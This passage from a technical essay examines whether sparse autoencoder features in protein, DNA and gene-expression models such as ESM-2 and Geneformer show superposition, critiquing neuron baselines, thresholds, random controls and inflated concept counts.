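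Their results also show that the number of matches depends strongly on the SAE. With the same network and dictionary width, the TopK SAE has almost three times as many matching pairs as the Matryoshka SAE, but only about a third more concepts. Simon and Zou counted up to 2,548 matches on that network with a dictionary half as wide. This may be partly because they used another kind of SAE and a somewhat different concept list, chose the best of 20 SAEs for each layer, and got the 2,548 from their best layer. Match counts for this one small network therefore range from 287 to 2,548. The number of concepts varies less, from 72 to 143, and the 143 comes from pooling six layers.

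As in InterPLM, the SAE preserved most of the information the network uses. ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from the vectors of ESM-2 3B. Parsan and colleagues gave it only the SAE's reconstruction of layer 36's vectors and removed the vectors of every other layer. The predicted structures were on average 3.2 ångströms from the experimental ones, compared with 3.1 for the unmodified model and 15.1 with all the vectors removed. But the test covered only 17 proteins and left out those that ESMFold already predicted badly.

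Hu and colleagues sorted enzymes using ESM-C, a newer protein model. The results available for this model are from 2026 and include no comparison with neurons. Its vectors have 2,560 coordinates, and its developers released an SAE for layer 60 that activates 64 of its 16,384 features per residue. In the enzyme task, the main baseline besides sequence search was a classifier that used only which three-letter fragments occur in the sequence. It classified 57.3% of the enzymes correctly, compared with 78.9% for the dictionary features.

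They also ran a harder test, in which they held out a whole class of enzymes during training and had the classifier predict which of seven broad groups that class belonged to. The classifier was right 47.7% of the time with dictionary features and 26.6% with fragments, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. These results show that ESM-C has learned a lot about enzymes beyond short sequence patterns, but not that the SAE was needed to extract it. Given the probe results of Adams and colleagues, a classifier trained on the 2,560 neurons might well perform about the same.

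Individual features carry little of this information. The best one for hydrolases, enzymes that break bonds using water, tracks a catalytic site found in one common hydrolase structure. Its *mutual information* with the class (how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the class) is 0.025. Hydrolases make up 1,100 of the 4,868 enzymes, so knowing the class for certain would give at least 0.53 on the same scale, and the feature gives at most 5% of that. Enzymes with unrelated structures can catalyse the same kind of reaction, so individual dictionary features may detect a concept this broad as poorly as individual neurons do.

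### A small DNA model

Guan and colleagues extended InterPLM's approach to HyenaDNA, a small model that reads human DNA one nucleotide at a time. They trained an SAE with 8,192 dictionary features on the third layer's 256-coordinate vectors and compared the features with their JASPAR labels. They counted a feature as active when its value exceeded 0.15, instead of choosing the best of several thresholds.

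Some features tracked a single type of nucleotide. For example, f/357 peaked at cytosines along a 500-nucleotide stretch. Others matched binding motifs, including two for zinc-finger proteins and one for a protein family involved in muscle development. In both groups, precision was fairly high but recall varied. Guan and colleagues conclude that even small DNA models learn biologically meaningful structure.

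The study did not score the neurons, which makes its result especially hard to interpret. A model that reads DNA letter by letter has to represent which letter it is reading, and 256 coordinates are more than enough for four letters. A neuron might track cytosine as accurately as feature f/357 does. The binding motifs are more interesting, but without a neuron baseline, the result shows only that the SAE can find them.

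### Single units before sparse autoencoders

Biologists found some meaningful neurons in protein models before anyone trained an SAE on one. Alley, Khimulya and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Rational Protein Engineering with Sequence-Based Deep Representation Learning*, trained UniRep, a recurrent network that reads a protein one residue at a time and predicts the next. One of its 1,900 units tends to have high activation in helices and low activation in the strands that form sheets, but its correlations with the two labels were only about a third in magnitude, so it was far from detecting either one cleanly.

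Helices are very common, which again favours single units, because even a unit that mixes several properties can correlate with such a common one. The dictionary features of Adams and colleagues divide helices more finely. Some fire only at the start of a helix, some only when the helix is buried inside the protein, and some only when it is long enough. These features may be closer to what the network uses, or the SAE may have split a general helix feature into narrower ones.

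DNA researchers had a similar test much earlier. In a convolutional network, each *filter* in the first layer slides along the sequence and responds to one short pattern, which researchers can compare directly with the motifs in JASPAR. The filters match whole motifs in some networks and only fragments in others.

Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation Learning of Genomic Sequence Motifs with Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the design of the network largely determines which of these happens. They made artificial DNA sequences containing known motifs from a set of 12 and trained networks to recognise them. The networks had 30 filters in the first layer and differed in their *max-pooling*, a step that replaces each window of neighbouring positions with the highest activation in it.

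With a small window, later layers still receive information about roughly where each filter fired. One filter can then detect the left half of a motif and another the right half, and a later layer can check that the halves are next to each other. A large window discards the positions, so half a motif is much less useful and the network learns to detect the whole motif with one filter. Koo and Eddy found partial motifs in the networks with small windows and whole motifs in those with large ones, although both kinds could classify the sequences well.

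Counting filters that match JASPAR motifs would give very different results for networks that had learned the same 12 motifs. A shortage of filters can't explain the difference, because there were 30 filters for 12 motifs. How later layers use single units can affect whether those units match known concepts.

### The comparisons side by side

Dictionary features did better than individual neurons in all three studies that compare them, which used F1, automated interpretation and expert ratings. Domain-level recall is therefore unlikely to fully explain the gap in InterPLM. But all three studies use ESM-2, and only InterPLM counts matches against residue labels. Their agreement is good evidence about ESM-2, much weaker evidence about protein models in general, and weaker still about DNA models.

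| Study | Network and layer | Dictionary width | Labels and measure | Dictionary features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2 8M, layers 1–6 | 10,240 | 433 Swiss-Prot concepts, F1 above 0.5 | Up to 2,548 matches per layer, 143 concepts in all | Up to 46 matches per layer, 15 concepts in all |
| Gujral and colleagues | ESM-2 | Several SAEs and transcoders | Gene Ontology terms and automated interpretation | More interpretable | Less interpretable |
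| Adams and colleagues | ESM-2 650M | 4,096 in the comparison of layers | Blinded expert ratings | About 80% interpretable | Very few interpretable |
| Adams and colleagues | ESM-2 650M, several layers | 4,096 in the comparison of layers | Linear probes on four tasks | About equal, better for helices and strands | About equal when read together |
| Parsan and colleagues | ESM-2 3B and 8M | 20,480 | 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, F1 above 0.5 | 233 concepts (3B), 72 or 95 (8M) | No comparison |
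| Hu and colleagues | ESM-C 6B, layer 60 | 16,384 | 161 enzyme classes, accuracy | 78.9% | No comparison |
| Guan and colleagues | HyenaDNA, layer 3 | 8,192 | JASPAR sites, precision and recall | Fairly high precision, variable recall | No comparison |
| *LAMBDA* | Evo 2 | One feature tested | Prophage regions, Matthews correlation | 0.636 | No single-neuron test; 0.680 for a trained classifier |

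## Controls that make the comparison fair

Dictionary features matched far more concepts than neurons did, but the comparison was uneven. InterPLM evaluated 32 times as many features as neurons, using thresholds that suit sparse activations. The features' directions were also learned in training the dictionary, while the neurons' axes were already fixed by the network. Any of these differences could produce a gap even in a network without superposition.

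### The number of candidates

At most 46 of the 320 neurons in any layer matched a concept, or 14%. The best layer for dictionary features had 2,548 matches among 10,240 features, or 25%. The total is 55 times higher for features, but the rate is only 1.7 times higher. The difference in rates is smaller still if the 2,548 counts pairs of features and concepts rather than distinct features.

Neither figure is a fair comparison by itself. The total grows with the dictionary's width, which the researcher chooses, and the rate penalizes the dictionary for features whose subjects Swiss-Prot doesn't label. A compromise is to draw 320 dictionary features at random, count the concepts they match, and average over many draws. The published totals suggest that a draw would contain roughly 80 matches on average. Those would cover about 62 concepts if the layer's matches were spread evenly over all 143,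 and fewer if they weren't. Neurons matched 15 concepts, so the features would probably still match more, but at most about four times as many.

More candidates also means more lucky matches. If each unit has a chance $p$ of matching a given concept by luck, the chance that at least one of $m$ units does so is

$$1 - (1 - p)^m$$

assuming that the units are independent. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, this is 3% for 320 neurons and 64% for 10,240 dictionary features.

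Simon and Zou's held-out test removes most of this luck. At the same $p$, the 4.4 million pairs of features and concepts in a layer would produce about 443 lucky matches on the validation proteins. If luck on the test proteins were independent, one in 10,000 of those matches would pass again, for an expected total of 0.04. Related proteins in both halves make the two tests less independent, but the gap between 0.04 and 2,548 is large.

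Testing on held-out proteins doesn't rule out every chance match, because a random direction that happens to lie close to the one that marks a concept will track the concept in new proteins too. In many dimensions, testing more random directions improves the closest match only slightly. The cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one in 320 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{320} \approx 0.056$. The closest of 320 random directions typically reaches about 0.16, and the closest of 10,240 about 0.22, where 1 would mean the same direction. Real activation vectors vary much more along some directions than others, which makes chance matches more common than this estimate implies, so it is better to measure how often they occur.

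Simon and Zou shuffled the values inside each of ESM-2's weight matrices and bias vectors, which keeps the numbers but destroys the arrangement that training produced. They then computed new activation vectors, trained new SAEs and scored the features as before. These SAEs also had 10,240 features, none of which matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The researchers tried only 6 SAE settings per layer for the shuffled network, compared with 20 for the real one, but since no features matched, 14 more would probably not have changed the result much.

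Those 20 settings give the SAEs a less obvious advantage over the neurons. For each layer, Simon and Zou kept the SAE whose features best matched the concepts on a fifth of the validation set. The selected features therefore came from 204,800 candidates per layer, while the neurons had no settings to tune. One remedy is to choose the SAE by reconstruction error and sparsity, without using the concept labels. Another is to create 20 variants of the neurons as well, for example by randomly rotating their axes, and keep the best by the same rule.

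A stricter correction comes from statistics. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), the question is which of 512 highly active dictionary features in a small language model carry information about the sentiment of film reviews. Each feature gets a synthetic copy, called a *knockoff*, that has the same correlations with the other features but adds nothing about sentiment. A classifier then receives both, and each feature $j$ gets the score

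$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the copy. Useless features should score below zero as often as above it, so the number of very negative scores gives an estimate of how many very positive ones are flukes. With the cut-off set for at most 10% false discoveries on average, 129 features passed.

I think Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations. The classifier's penalty favours using one feature out of several similar ones, so a good sentiment feature can fail because the classifier used a near-duplicate instead. For a protein dictionary with about 18 matches per concept, this filter would remove many true matches along with the chance ones. It would be useful for counting how many features add information about a concept, provided that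 neurons went through the same filter.

### Rescaled neurons and low values

Unlike dictionary features, residual-stream neurons can be negative. To score both with the same code, Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's activation $a$ by its smallest and largest values in their Swiss-Prot sample:

$$a' = \frac{a - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

They then applied the usual thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and counted the neuron as on when its rescaled activation exceeded the threshold. If a neuron signals zinc fingers by dropping to its lowest values, its rescaled activation there is close to 0 and it counts as off, so this scoring misses the signal even if it is reliable.

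The thresholds can also miss the useful part of a neuron's range. For example, a neuron might usually stay between −1 and 1 but fall to −20 on a few odd residues and never exceed 5. The five thresholds then correspond to original values of −20, −16.25, −7.5, −5 and 0. Even at the highest threshold, the neuron is on for about half of all residues. If values above 3 marked some domain, detecting this would require a threshold of 0.92, which the procedure never tries. Dictionary features avoid this problem because zero stays at zero after rescaling, and the lowest threshold exactly separates active residues from inactive ones.

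A unit that is on too often can't match a rare concept. A match needs a precision above one third, so a matching unit can be on for at most three times as many residues as the concept covers. A neuron that is on for half of all residues can't match a concept that covers less than a sixth of them, and most concepts are far rarer than that. If the validation proteins average 300 residues, a concept with 1,500 labelled residues covers 0.02% of all residues, and a matching unit can be on for at most 0.06%.

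A fair comparison scores both the high and low activations of each neuron and sets thresholds by rank. Subtracting the neuron's median $m$ and splitting the result into two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - m)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(m - a)$, turns 320 neurons into 640 candidates. The thresholds are then placed so that each unit is on for, for example, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% or 3% of residues, and dictionary features use the same firing rates. The language-model comparison by Cunningham and colleagues was also one-sided, because they replaced negative values of residual-stream coordinates with zero before scoring them.

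This correction would help only where a concept has a strong effect on a single neuron. In the earlier example of a concept spread evenly over 1,280 neurons, each neuron shifts by a ninth of its standard deviation. If a neuron counted as on only for the top 0.1% of its values, it would be on about 1.4 times as often for residues with the concept as for others. For a concept that covers 0.1% of residues, the precision would be about 0.14%, far below a third. If neurons still failed with fair thresholds, that would therefore be much better evidence that the concepts are spread over many neurons.

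Other simple clean-ups can matter as much as the choice of threshold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used language models to match entries between databases, such as an Arabic term from one conference's vocabulary with its English counterpart in another's. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. On the Arabic terms, the model's ordinary activation vectors scored 0.595 and dictionary features scored 0.722. Much of the content of the ordinary vectors was common to all terms. Removing their average and the single strongest shared direction raised their score to 0.702, so most of the dictionary's lead had come from this shared component. On another task, matching mathematical statements between the proof systems Lean 4 and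 Metamath, the same clean-up lowered the score from 0.210 to 0.151, while dictionary features reached 0.661. Since the clean-up can help or hurt, researchers have to test it on the task they are studying.

### Whether the neuron axes are special

Even with fair thresholds, there is no strong reason to expect residual-stream coordinates to carry meaning. A random rotation can test whether they do. The researcher picks a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, replaces every activation vector $x$ with $Qx$, and scores the 320 new coordinates exactly as if they were neurons. The rotation changes only the axes and preserves lengths, angles and everything a linear probe could read from the vectors.

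Bau and colleagues used this test on image networks in *Network Dissection* (2017). They matched single units with labelled objects, parts and textures, and found far fewer matches after rotating the axes. The labelled concepts therefore aligned better with single units than with arbitrary directions in those networks, where a ReLU acts on each unit separately.

If rotated coordinates in ESM-2 matched about as many concepts as the neurons do, the neurons would be no better than arbitrary directions, and their low count would show only that arbitrary directions rarely line up with concepts. If rotation eliminated most of the 46 matches, the neuron axes would carry some meaning, and it would be more informative that most concepts don't line up with them. But neither result distinguishes basis misalignment from superposition. In the misaligned case, some set of at most $d$ directions has one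 concept on each, and a random rotation is very unlikely to produce that set.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is the simplest way to search for such a set. It finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. But the directions of greatest variance often don't match the features. In the earlier example of two features turned by 45 degrees, if both are equally common and equally strong, the data vary by nearly the same amount in every direction, so the variance gives almost no information about which directions are the features.

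*Independent component analysis* (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as independent of each other as possible. In practice, this often means directions whose values are distributed very differently from a bell curve, as those of sparse features are. A common measure of this difference is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and large for a quantity that is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. A feature that is on for 1% of residues has an excess kurtosis of about 95, and the sum of two such independent features has about half that. If the axes start along the sum and difference of the two features, an algorithm that rotates the axes to maximise kurtosis will therefore turn them by 45 degrees and recover the original pair.

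Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs on language models with both methods, the neuron axes and random directions. They took 150 features from each and scored how accurately written descriptions predicted the features' activity. The SAE, whose dictionary was twice as wide as the activation vector, did far better than the alternatives in the early layers, but ICA had caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE was barely ahead of the others. ICA can return at most $d$ components, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, so in layer 4 a set of directions that was not overcomplete was about as easy to describe as one that was. The descriptions may also have been too crude to detect a difference, since later layers are harder to describe.

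The closest comparison with InterPLM would be a dictionary trained the same way but with width $d$, or 320 features instead of 10,240. If it covered nearly as many concepts as the wide one, the neurons' failure would look like misalignment, because 320 better-chosen directions would have been enough. Poor coverage would be harder to interpret, because a narrow SAE reduces its loss most by reconstructing common, strong features and may leave out rare domains even if the network gives each of them a direction at right angles to the rest. Training dictionaries at several widths from 320 upwards and plotting the number of concepts each covers would help.

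All these methods assume that the network represents a concept as a direction. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. First, features can be orthogonal to each other but not line up with neurons, and ICA or a narrow dictionary could find those. Second, the network can represent features nonlinearly. Third, it can build representations by composition, without separate features. A concept stored in either of the last two ways might not be recoverable with any set of axes, so its absence from a narrow dictionary would not be evidence of how many features there are.

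### Random networks and random dictionaries

The shuffled version of ESM-2 still produced hundreds of dictionary features that tracked single amino acids. Each amino acid enters the network as its own vector, and a network with random weights preserves much of the difference between these vectors. Similarly, in language models, an SAE trained on a randomly initialised transformer can score about as well on the usual aggregate metrics as one trained on a real model, perhaps because text is made up of many sparse features that a random network largely preserves. A match between a feature and a biological concept is therefore evidence of learning only if the concept depends on context that a random network can't supply.

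Even a randomly initialised DNA model can produce vectors that a classifier can use. *LAMBDA* trained simple classifiers to tell viral from bacterial DNA, using vectors from either a pretrained model or a randomly initialised copy. For GENERanno, the Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.979 with pretraining and 0.418 without. For Nucleotide Transformer v2, it was 0.951 and 0.583. Pretraining clearly helps, but a researcher who saw only the 0.583 might well have concluded that the network had learned something about viruses.

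In InterPLM, the random baseline, a shuffled copy of ESM-2, matched no biological concepts, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. This control doesn't show how the network stores those concepts. A trained network would also match more concepts than its shuffled copy if it stored each one in its own orthogonal direction, rotated away from the neurons.

The opposite control keeps the trained network and randomises the dictionary. It measures how many matches many sparse directions would produce without training the SAE. Yang and colleagues ran it on their matching tasks, using a random dictionary with the same width and sparsity as the learned one. They also weighted each feature by its rarity, so features that fire on almost everything count for little. The table shows mean reciprocal ranks for Gemma-2-9B on four of the tasks.

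| Task | Activation vector | Random dictionary, weighted | Learned dictionary, unweighted | Learned dictionary, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Mouse to human anatomy | 0.812 | 0.788 | 0.801 | 0.886 |

The random dictionary did worse than the plain activation vector on every task, so width and sparsity alone gave no advantage. But the learned dictionary didn't beat the activation vector either until the researchers added the weighting. They also weighted the coordinates of the activation vector in a similar way, but it still did worse than the weighted dictionary on most tasks. This check was needed because otherwise they would have credited the dictionary with some of the improvement that came from the weighting.

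Lu and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on RumiFold's internal vectors. They labelled a feature only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. In the version of RumiFold that had also learned to predict Gene Ontology terms, 13.7% of the active features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. By that measure, roughly one label in twelve could be due to chance. The 1.1% is probably low partly because the untrained dictionary also set the standard that features had to beat.

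RumiFold reads its proteins through vectors from ESM-C, and a dictionary trained on those vectors had a higher match rate than RumiFold's, at 21.3%, but covered fewer concepts. Of 389 domains, motifs, binding sites and active sites, 61 had a dedicated feature in ESM-C and 118 in RumiFold. Most of the labelled features in ESM-C detect protein families, so many of them raise the match rate without covering more of these concepts. The ranking of the two networks therefore depends on whether a study reports the match rate or the number of concepts covered. Lu and colleagues give no figures for neurons, so neither measure shows whether single coordinates of RumiFold's vectors would have done worse.

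### One feature on many genomes

Random baselines protect against chance matches, but a real match may still fail on new data. *LAMBDA* provides an independent test of the prophage feature f/19746 in Evo 2, which other researchers discovered. On 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages, the feature's performance varied so much between genomes that a single one could have made it look almost perfect or almost useless.

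Before scoring the feature, the researchers also normalised its signal within each genome, smoothed it along the sequence, merged neighbouring hits and discarded weak or short ones. For the classifiers they tested, these steps removed many false positives and raised every model's score, so they would presumably help a noisy neuron too. A fair comparison would apply the same steps to the neuron, choose the best neuron on one set of genomes and test it on another, and report results for the feature and the neuron on each genome. Protein researchers could do the same with protein families.

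### Feed-forward neurons in language models

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in language models are much easier to interpret than the field had thought. They meant the hidden units of the MLP, the feed-forward block in each transformer layer, whereas the neurons in InterPLM are coordinates of the residual stream. An MLP computes a large set of hidden units from the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function to each one and adds the result back to the stream. Because the function acts on each unit separately, it distinguishes the hidden units' axes from other directions, unlike those of the residual stream.

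In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts the positive and negative values of a neuron as separate *poles*. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that grow offshoots during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If he is right, a neuron can respond to things that look unrelated even when the network has not run out of neurons.

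Cammarata stresses that the percentages depend heavily on the tools and on what counts as one job. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, reports that he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 from the same network to have one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and still finds several of its examples polysemantic. A fixed list of labels, as in Swiss-Prot, avoids this disagreement, but it also excludes offshoots that a person would recognise as related.

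The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a 35-billion-parameter model to zero on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their values were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This supports scoring both ends of a neuron's range at low firing rates, though residual-stream coordinates may behave differently. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 models and found less consistent results. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

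In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but only when its value is negative. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That makes neurons more usable, but it is weak evidence against superposition, because features that share a neuron should rarely be active together under superposition too.

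This suggests that InterPLM left out the strongest neuron baseline, though it doesn't contradict the finding that few residual-stream neurons in ESM-2 match a concept. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons gave as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing how a language model computes its answers. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward block, which has the same coordinates as the residual stream, so they tested neurons where neurons were least likely to do well. Each feed-forward block in ESM-2 8M has 1,280 hidden units. Scoring these against the 433 concepts would need no new labels and little new code.

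It is hard to guess how well the hidden units would match the labels, because ESM-2 8M is tiny compared with the language models in these studies. Cammarata found that smaller image networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If the same is true of protein models, a hidden unit might respond to beta barrels in general and fail to match the narrower label for TonB-dependent receptors. Scoring the units against merged labels as well would show whether this happens.

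Even if every hidden unit were monosemantic, there could still be superposition in the residual stream. Suppose each of the 1,280 units in a block detected exactly one concept and wrote its own direction into the stream. The stream has only 320 dimensions, so at most 320 of those directions could be at right angles to one another. The vectors that InterPLM studied would still have to represent four times as many features as they have dimensions.

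## Why many matches do not show that features outnumber neurons

To support step 4 of the argument from annotations, a researcher has to find more underlying features in one layer than the layer has dimensions. The match counts from InterPLM don't show this, even though 2,548 is far more than the layer's 320 dimensions. 2,548 is the number of matching entries in a dictionary whose size the researchers chose, and those entries match at most 143 different concepts.

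### Three counts from one experiment

InterPLM produced up to 2,548 matches in a layer from activation vectors with 320 dimensions. Reports of the result usually compare these matches with the 46 matching neurons, but neither number shows whether features outnumber dimensions. Showing that they do would require more than 320 distinct concepts, and InterPLM's matches covered only 143 across all layers.

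A network without superposition could produce the same results. If ESM-2 8M gave each of the 143 concepts its own direction, all at right angles to one another, the concepts would use 143 dimensions and leave 177 for everything else. If none of these directions lay close to a neuron axis, each neuron would respond to many concepts, so few neurons would match any of them. An SAE could still recover the directions and match all the concepts.

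The comparisons that Simon and Zou made are therefore good evidence of basis misalignment, but they don't distinguish it from superposition.

### Lists shorter than the number of dimensions

A count of matched concepts can't be larger than the list of concepts. InterPLM's list had 433 concepts, so its count could have exceeded 320 only if at least 74% of them had matched in a single layer. For larger networks, the list is often shorter than the activation vector, in which case the count can't exceed $d$ however many features the network represents.

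| Study and network | Dimensions | Concepts tested | Concepts matched | Matched per dimension | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, ESM-2 8M | 320 | 433 | 143 (six layers together) | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Parsan and colleagues, ESM-2 8M, TopK SAE | 320 | 476 | 95 | 0.30 | 1.49 |
| Parsan and colleagues, ESM-2 3B | 2,560 | 476 | 233 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

In Parsan and colleagues' results, the larger network matches more than twice as many concepts, but the number of matched concepts per dimension falls from 0.30 to 0.09. The number of dimensions grew eightfold while the list of concepts stayed the same, so this drop doesn't mean that the larger network has less superposition.

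Lists of specific residue patterns are short because each entry takes a lot of work. Hou and colleagues explain that to identify a motif by experiment, biologists have to locate protein regions that share a function and then align them to find the common pattern. InterPro and the Gene Ontology are much longer, but many of their labels apply to whole proteins or are nested within other labels.

### Why the number of matched features is too high

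Counting dictionary features does not make up for a list of concepts that is too short, because a dictionary can contain many features for one property. InterPLM has about 18 matches per concept.

The clearest case is glycine, one of the twenty amino acids. Simon and Zou report three dictionary features that track it, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Two of these fire on nearly every glycine and almost nowhere else. They may respond with different strengths in different surroundings, but both detect the same amino acid.

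The training loss encourages this kind of *feature splitting*. An SAE pays a penalty equal to the sum of its activation values. Because every dictionary direction has length 1, any exact reconstruction of a vector $x$ satisfies

$$\lVert x \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_k c_k v_k \Big\rVert \le \sum_k c_k$$

The penalty can't be lower than the length of $x$, and it reaches this minimum only if every active feature points in the same direction as $x$. The dictionary with the lowest penalty would therefore have a separate feature for every direction in which activation vectors occur. In practice, the width of the dictionary limits how many directions can have their own feature.

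Suppose that a domain has two subtypes, and that the network represents them as

$$x_A = \cos\theta \, e_1 + \sin\theta \, e_2, \qquad x_B = \cos\theta \, e_1 - \sin\theta \, e_2$$

where $e_1$ marks the domain and $e_2$ marks the difference between the subtypes. An SAE could have one feature for the domain and others for the difference, at a cost of $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ for each vector. With a feature for each subtype instead, the cost is 1. At an angle of 30 degrees, the first dictionary costs 1.37, so training favours the second. If the domain had ten subtypes spread out in the same plane, a wide enough dictionary could learn ten features from two dimensions. A TopK SAE has a similar incentive, because a feature that matches the whole vector uses only one of its $k$ places.

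Some split features do correspond to different properties. The kinase features in InterPLM fire on different parts of the binding site, and the network may represent those parts separately. The number of matched concepts can therefore be well below the number of underlying features while the number of matched features is well above it.

Parsan and colleagues found that the number of matches in ESM-2 3B also depends on the kind of SAE, even when the number of matched concepts stays the same.

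The total size of the dictionary is even less informative. When Setlur and colleagues searched for the best SAE settings for ESM-2 8M, they tried widths of 2,560, 5,120, 10,240 and 20,480. All of these are at least eight times the number of dimensions, so the search could not have produced a dictionary with fewer features than dimensions. Training also left few features inactive, at most 580 of 10,240 in each of the three layers they selected.

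### 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions

Kendiukhov reports the largest count. He trained an SAE on each layer of two gene-expression models, Geneformer and scGPT, and concluded that Geneformer represents "at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions", which he describes as a compression ratio of over 70.

This ratio follows almost entirely from the design of the study. Kendiukhov made each dictionary four times as wide as the activation vector, which gives $4 \times 1{,}152 = 4{,}608$ features per layer. Geneformer has 18 layers, for a total of 82,944 features, and 419 of these never fired on held-out data. The remaining 82,525 features are about 72 times the number of dimensions, which matches the fourfold width multiplied by the 18 layers. For scGPT, which has 12 layers, the same calculation gives 48, and the actual ratio is 47.9. Dictionaries eight times as wide as the vector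 would have roughly doubled both ratios, unless many more features had never fired.

The total feature count also comes from 18 layers but is compared with the dimensions of only one. Each layer has its own activation vector with 1,152 dimensions, so the total should be compared with $18 \times 1{,}152 = 20{,}736$ dimensions, which lowers the ratio to 4.

Kendiukhov found that only 2–3% of features in a layer have a counterpart with a similar direction in the next layer. He also concludes that features carrying biological content are "rebuilt at every layer", so counting each layer's features separately can count the same concept more than once. For example, the cell cycle is counted again whenever a layer represents it in a new direction. Part of the mismatch between layers may also come from the SAEs, since Parsan and colleagues caution that SAEs can learn different features even when trained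 on the same data.

#### The comparison with linear axes

Kendiukhov argued for superposition by comparing the features with the axes from a *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which, like PCA, finds orthogonal directions ordered by how much of the data they account for. He counted a feature as aligned if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the top 50 axes. Only 189 features were aligned, so he described the other 99.8% as invisible to SVD.

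But 1,152-dimensional vectors have up to 1,152 such axes, and he used only 50. A network without superposition would fail this test too, even if it had exactly 1,152 features, all at right angles to each other. The squared cosines between one axis and all these features add up to 1, and $0.7^2$ is 0.49, so at most two features can meet the 0.7 threshold on any axis. At most 100 of the 1,152 features could align with the top 50 axes, and at least 91% would count as invisible.

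*Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models*, a post about the same atlases, says that with methods such as PCA "you would be looking at 0.2% of the representational structure". That 0.2% is a share of dictionary features. The top 50 axes capture 31–38% of the variance in the activation vectors, and the full set of axes captures all of it. The SAEs explain 77–85% of the variance, but they select 32 of 4,608 directions for each gene, while the 50 axes are the same for every gene. The SAEs could have the same advantage if the features were sparse and orthogonal.

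The comparison does show that most of the annotated biology doesn't lie along the directions of greatest variance, which is another case of misalignment. About 52.5% of the unaligned features have an annotation, compared with 14.3% of the aligned ones.

#### Nearly orthogonal directions

Kendiukhov also reports that the dictionary directions are well separated, with a mean absolute cosine similarity between 0.033 and 0.040, depending on the layer. For random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected value is about

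$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

which is 0.024 for $d = 1{,}152$. The learned directions therefore overlap somewhat more than random ones would. The same is true of scGPT, where random directions would average 0.035 and the reported values run from 0.038 to 0.049. In high-dimensional spaces most pairs of directions are nearly orthogonal anyway, so a small average says little about whether the directions correspond to separate concepts.

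The average also barely changes when features split. If every feature in a dictionary of 4,608 random directions had ten near-copies with a cosine of 0.9, the mean would rise by only about 0.002, because each feature is still compared with nearly 4,600 others.

#### Annotated features in a single layer

A better argument for superposition in Geneformer counts only the annotated features in each layer. There are 43,241 annotated features in all, or about 2,400 per layer, which is still twice the number of dimensions.

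However, many of these features share their annotations. The early layers have 2,050–2,650 significant pairs of a feature and a KEGG pathway. KEGG has only 586 pathway maps, so each map must be paired with at least 3.5 features on average. Kendiukhov also grouped features that tend to be active together, and found only 6 to 12 groups in each layer. The six groups in the first layer correspond to broad themes such as the cell cycle, metabolism and translation. These groups are too coarse to be a count of underlying features, but they show that the answer depends heavily on what counts as one concept.

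### More readable labels than dimensions

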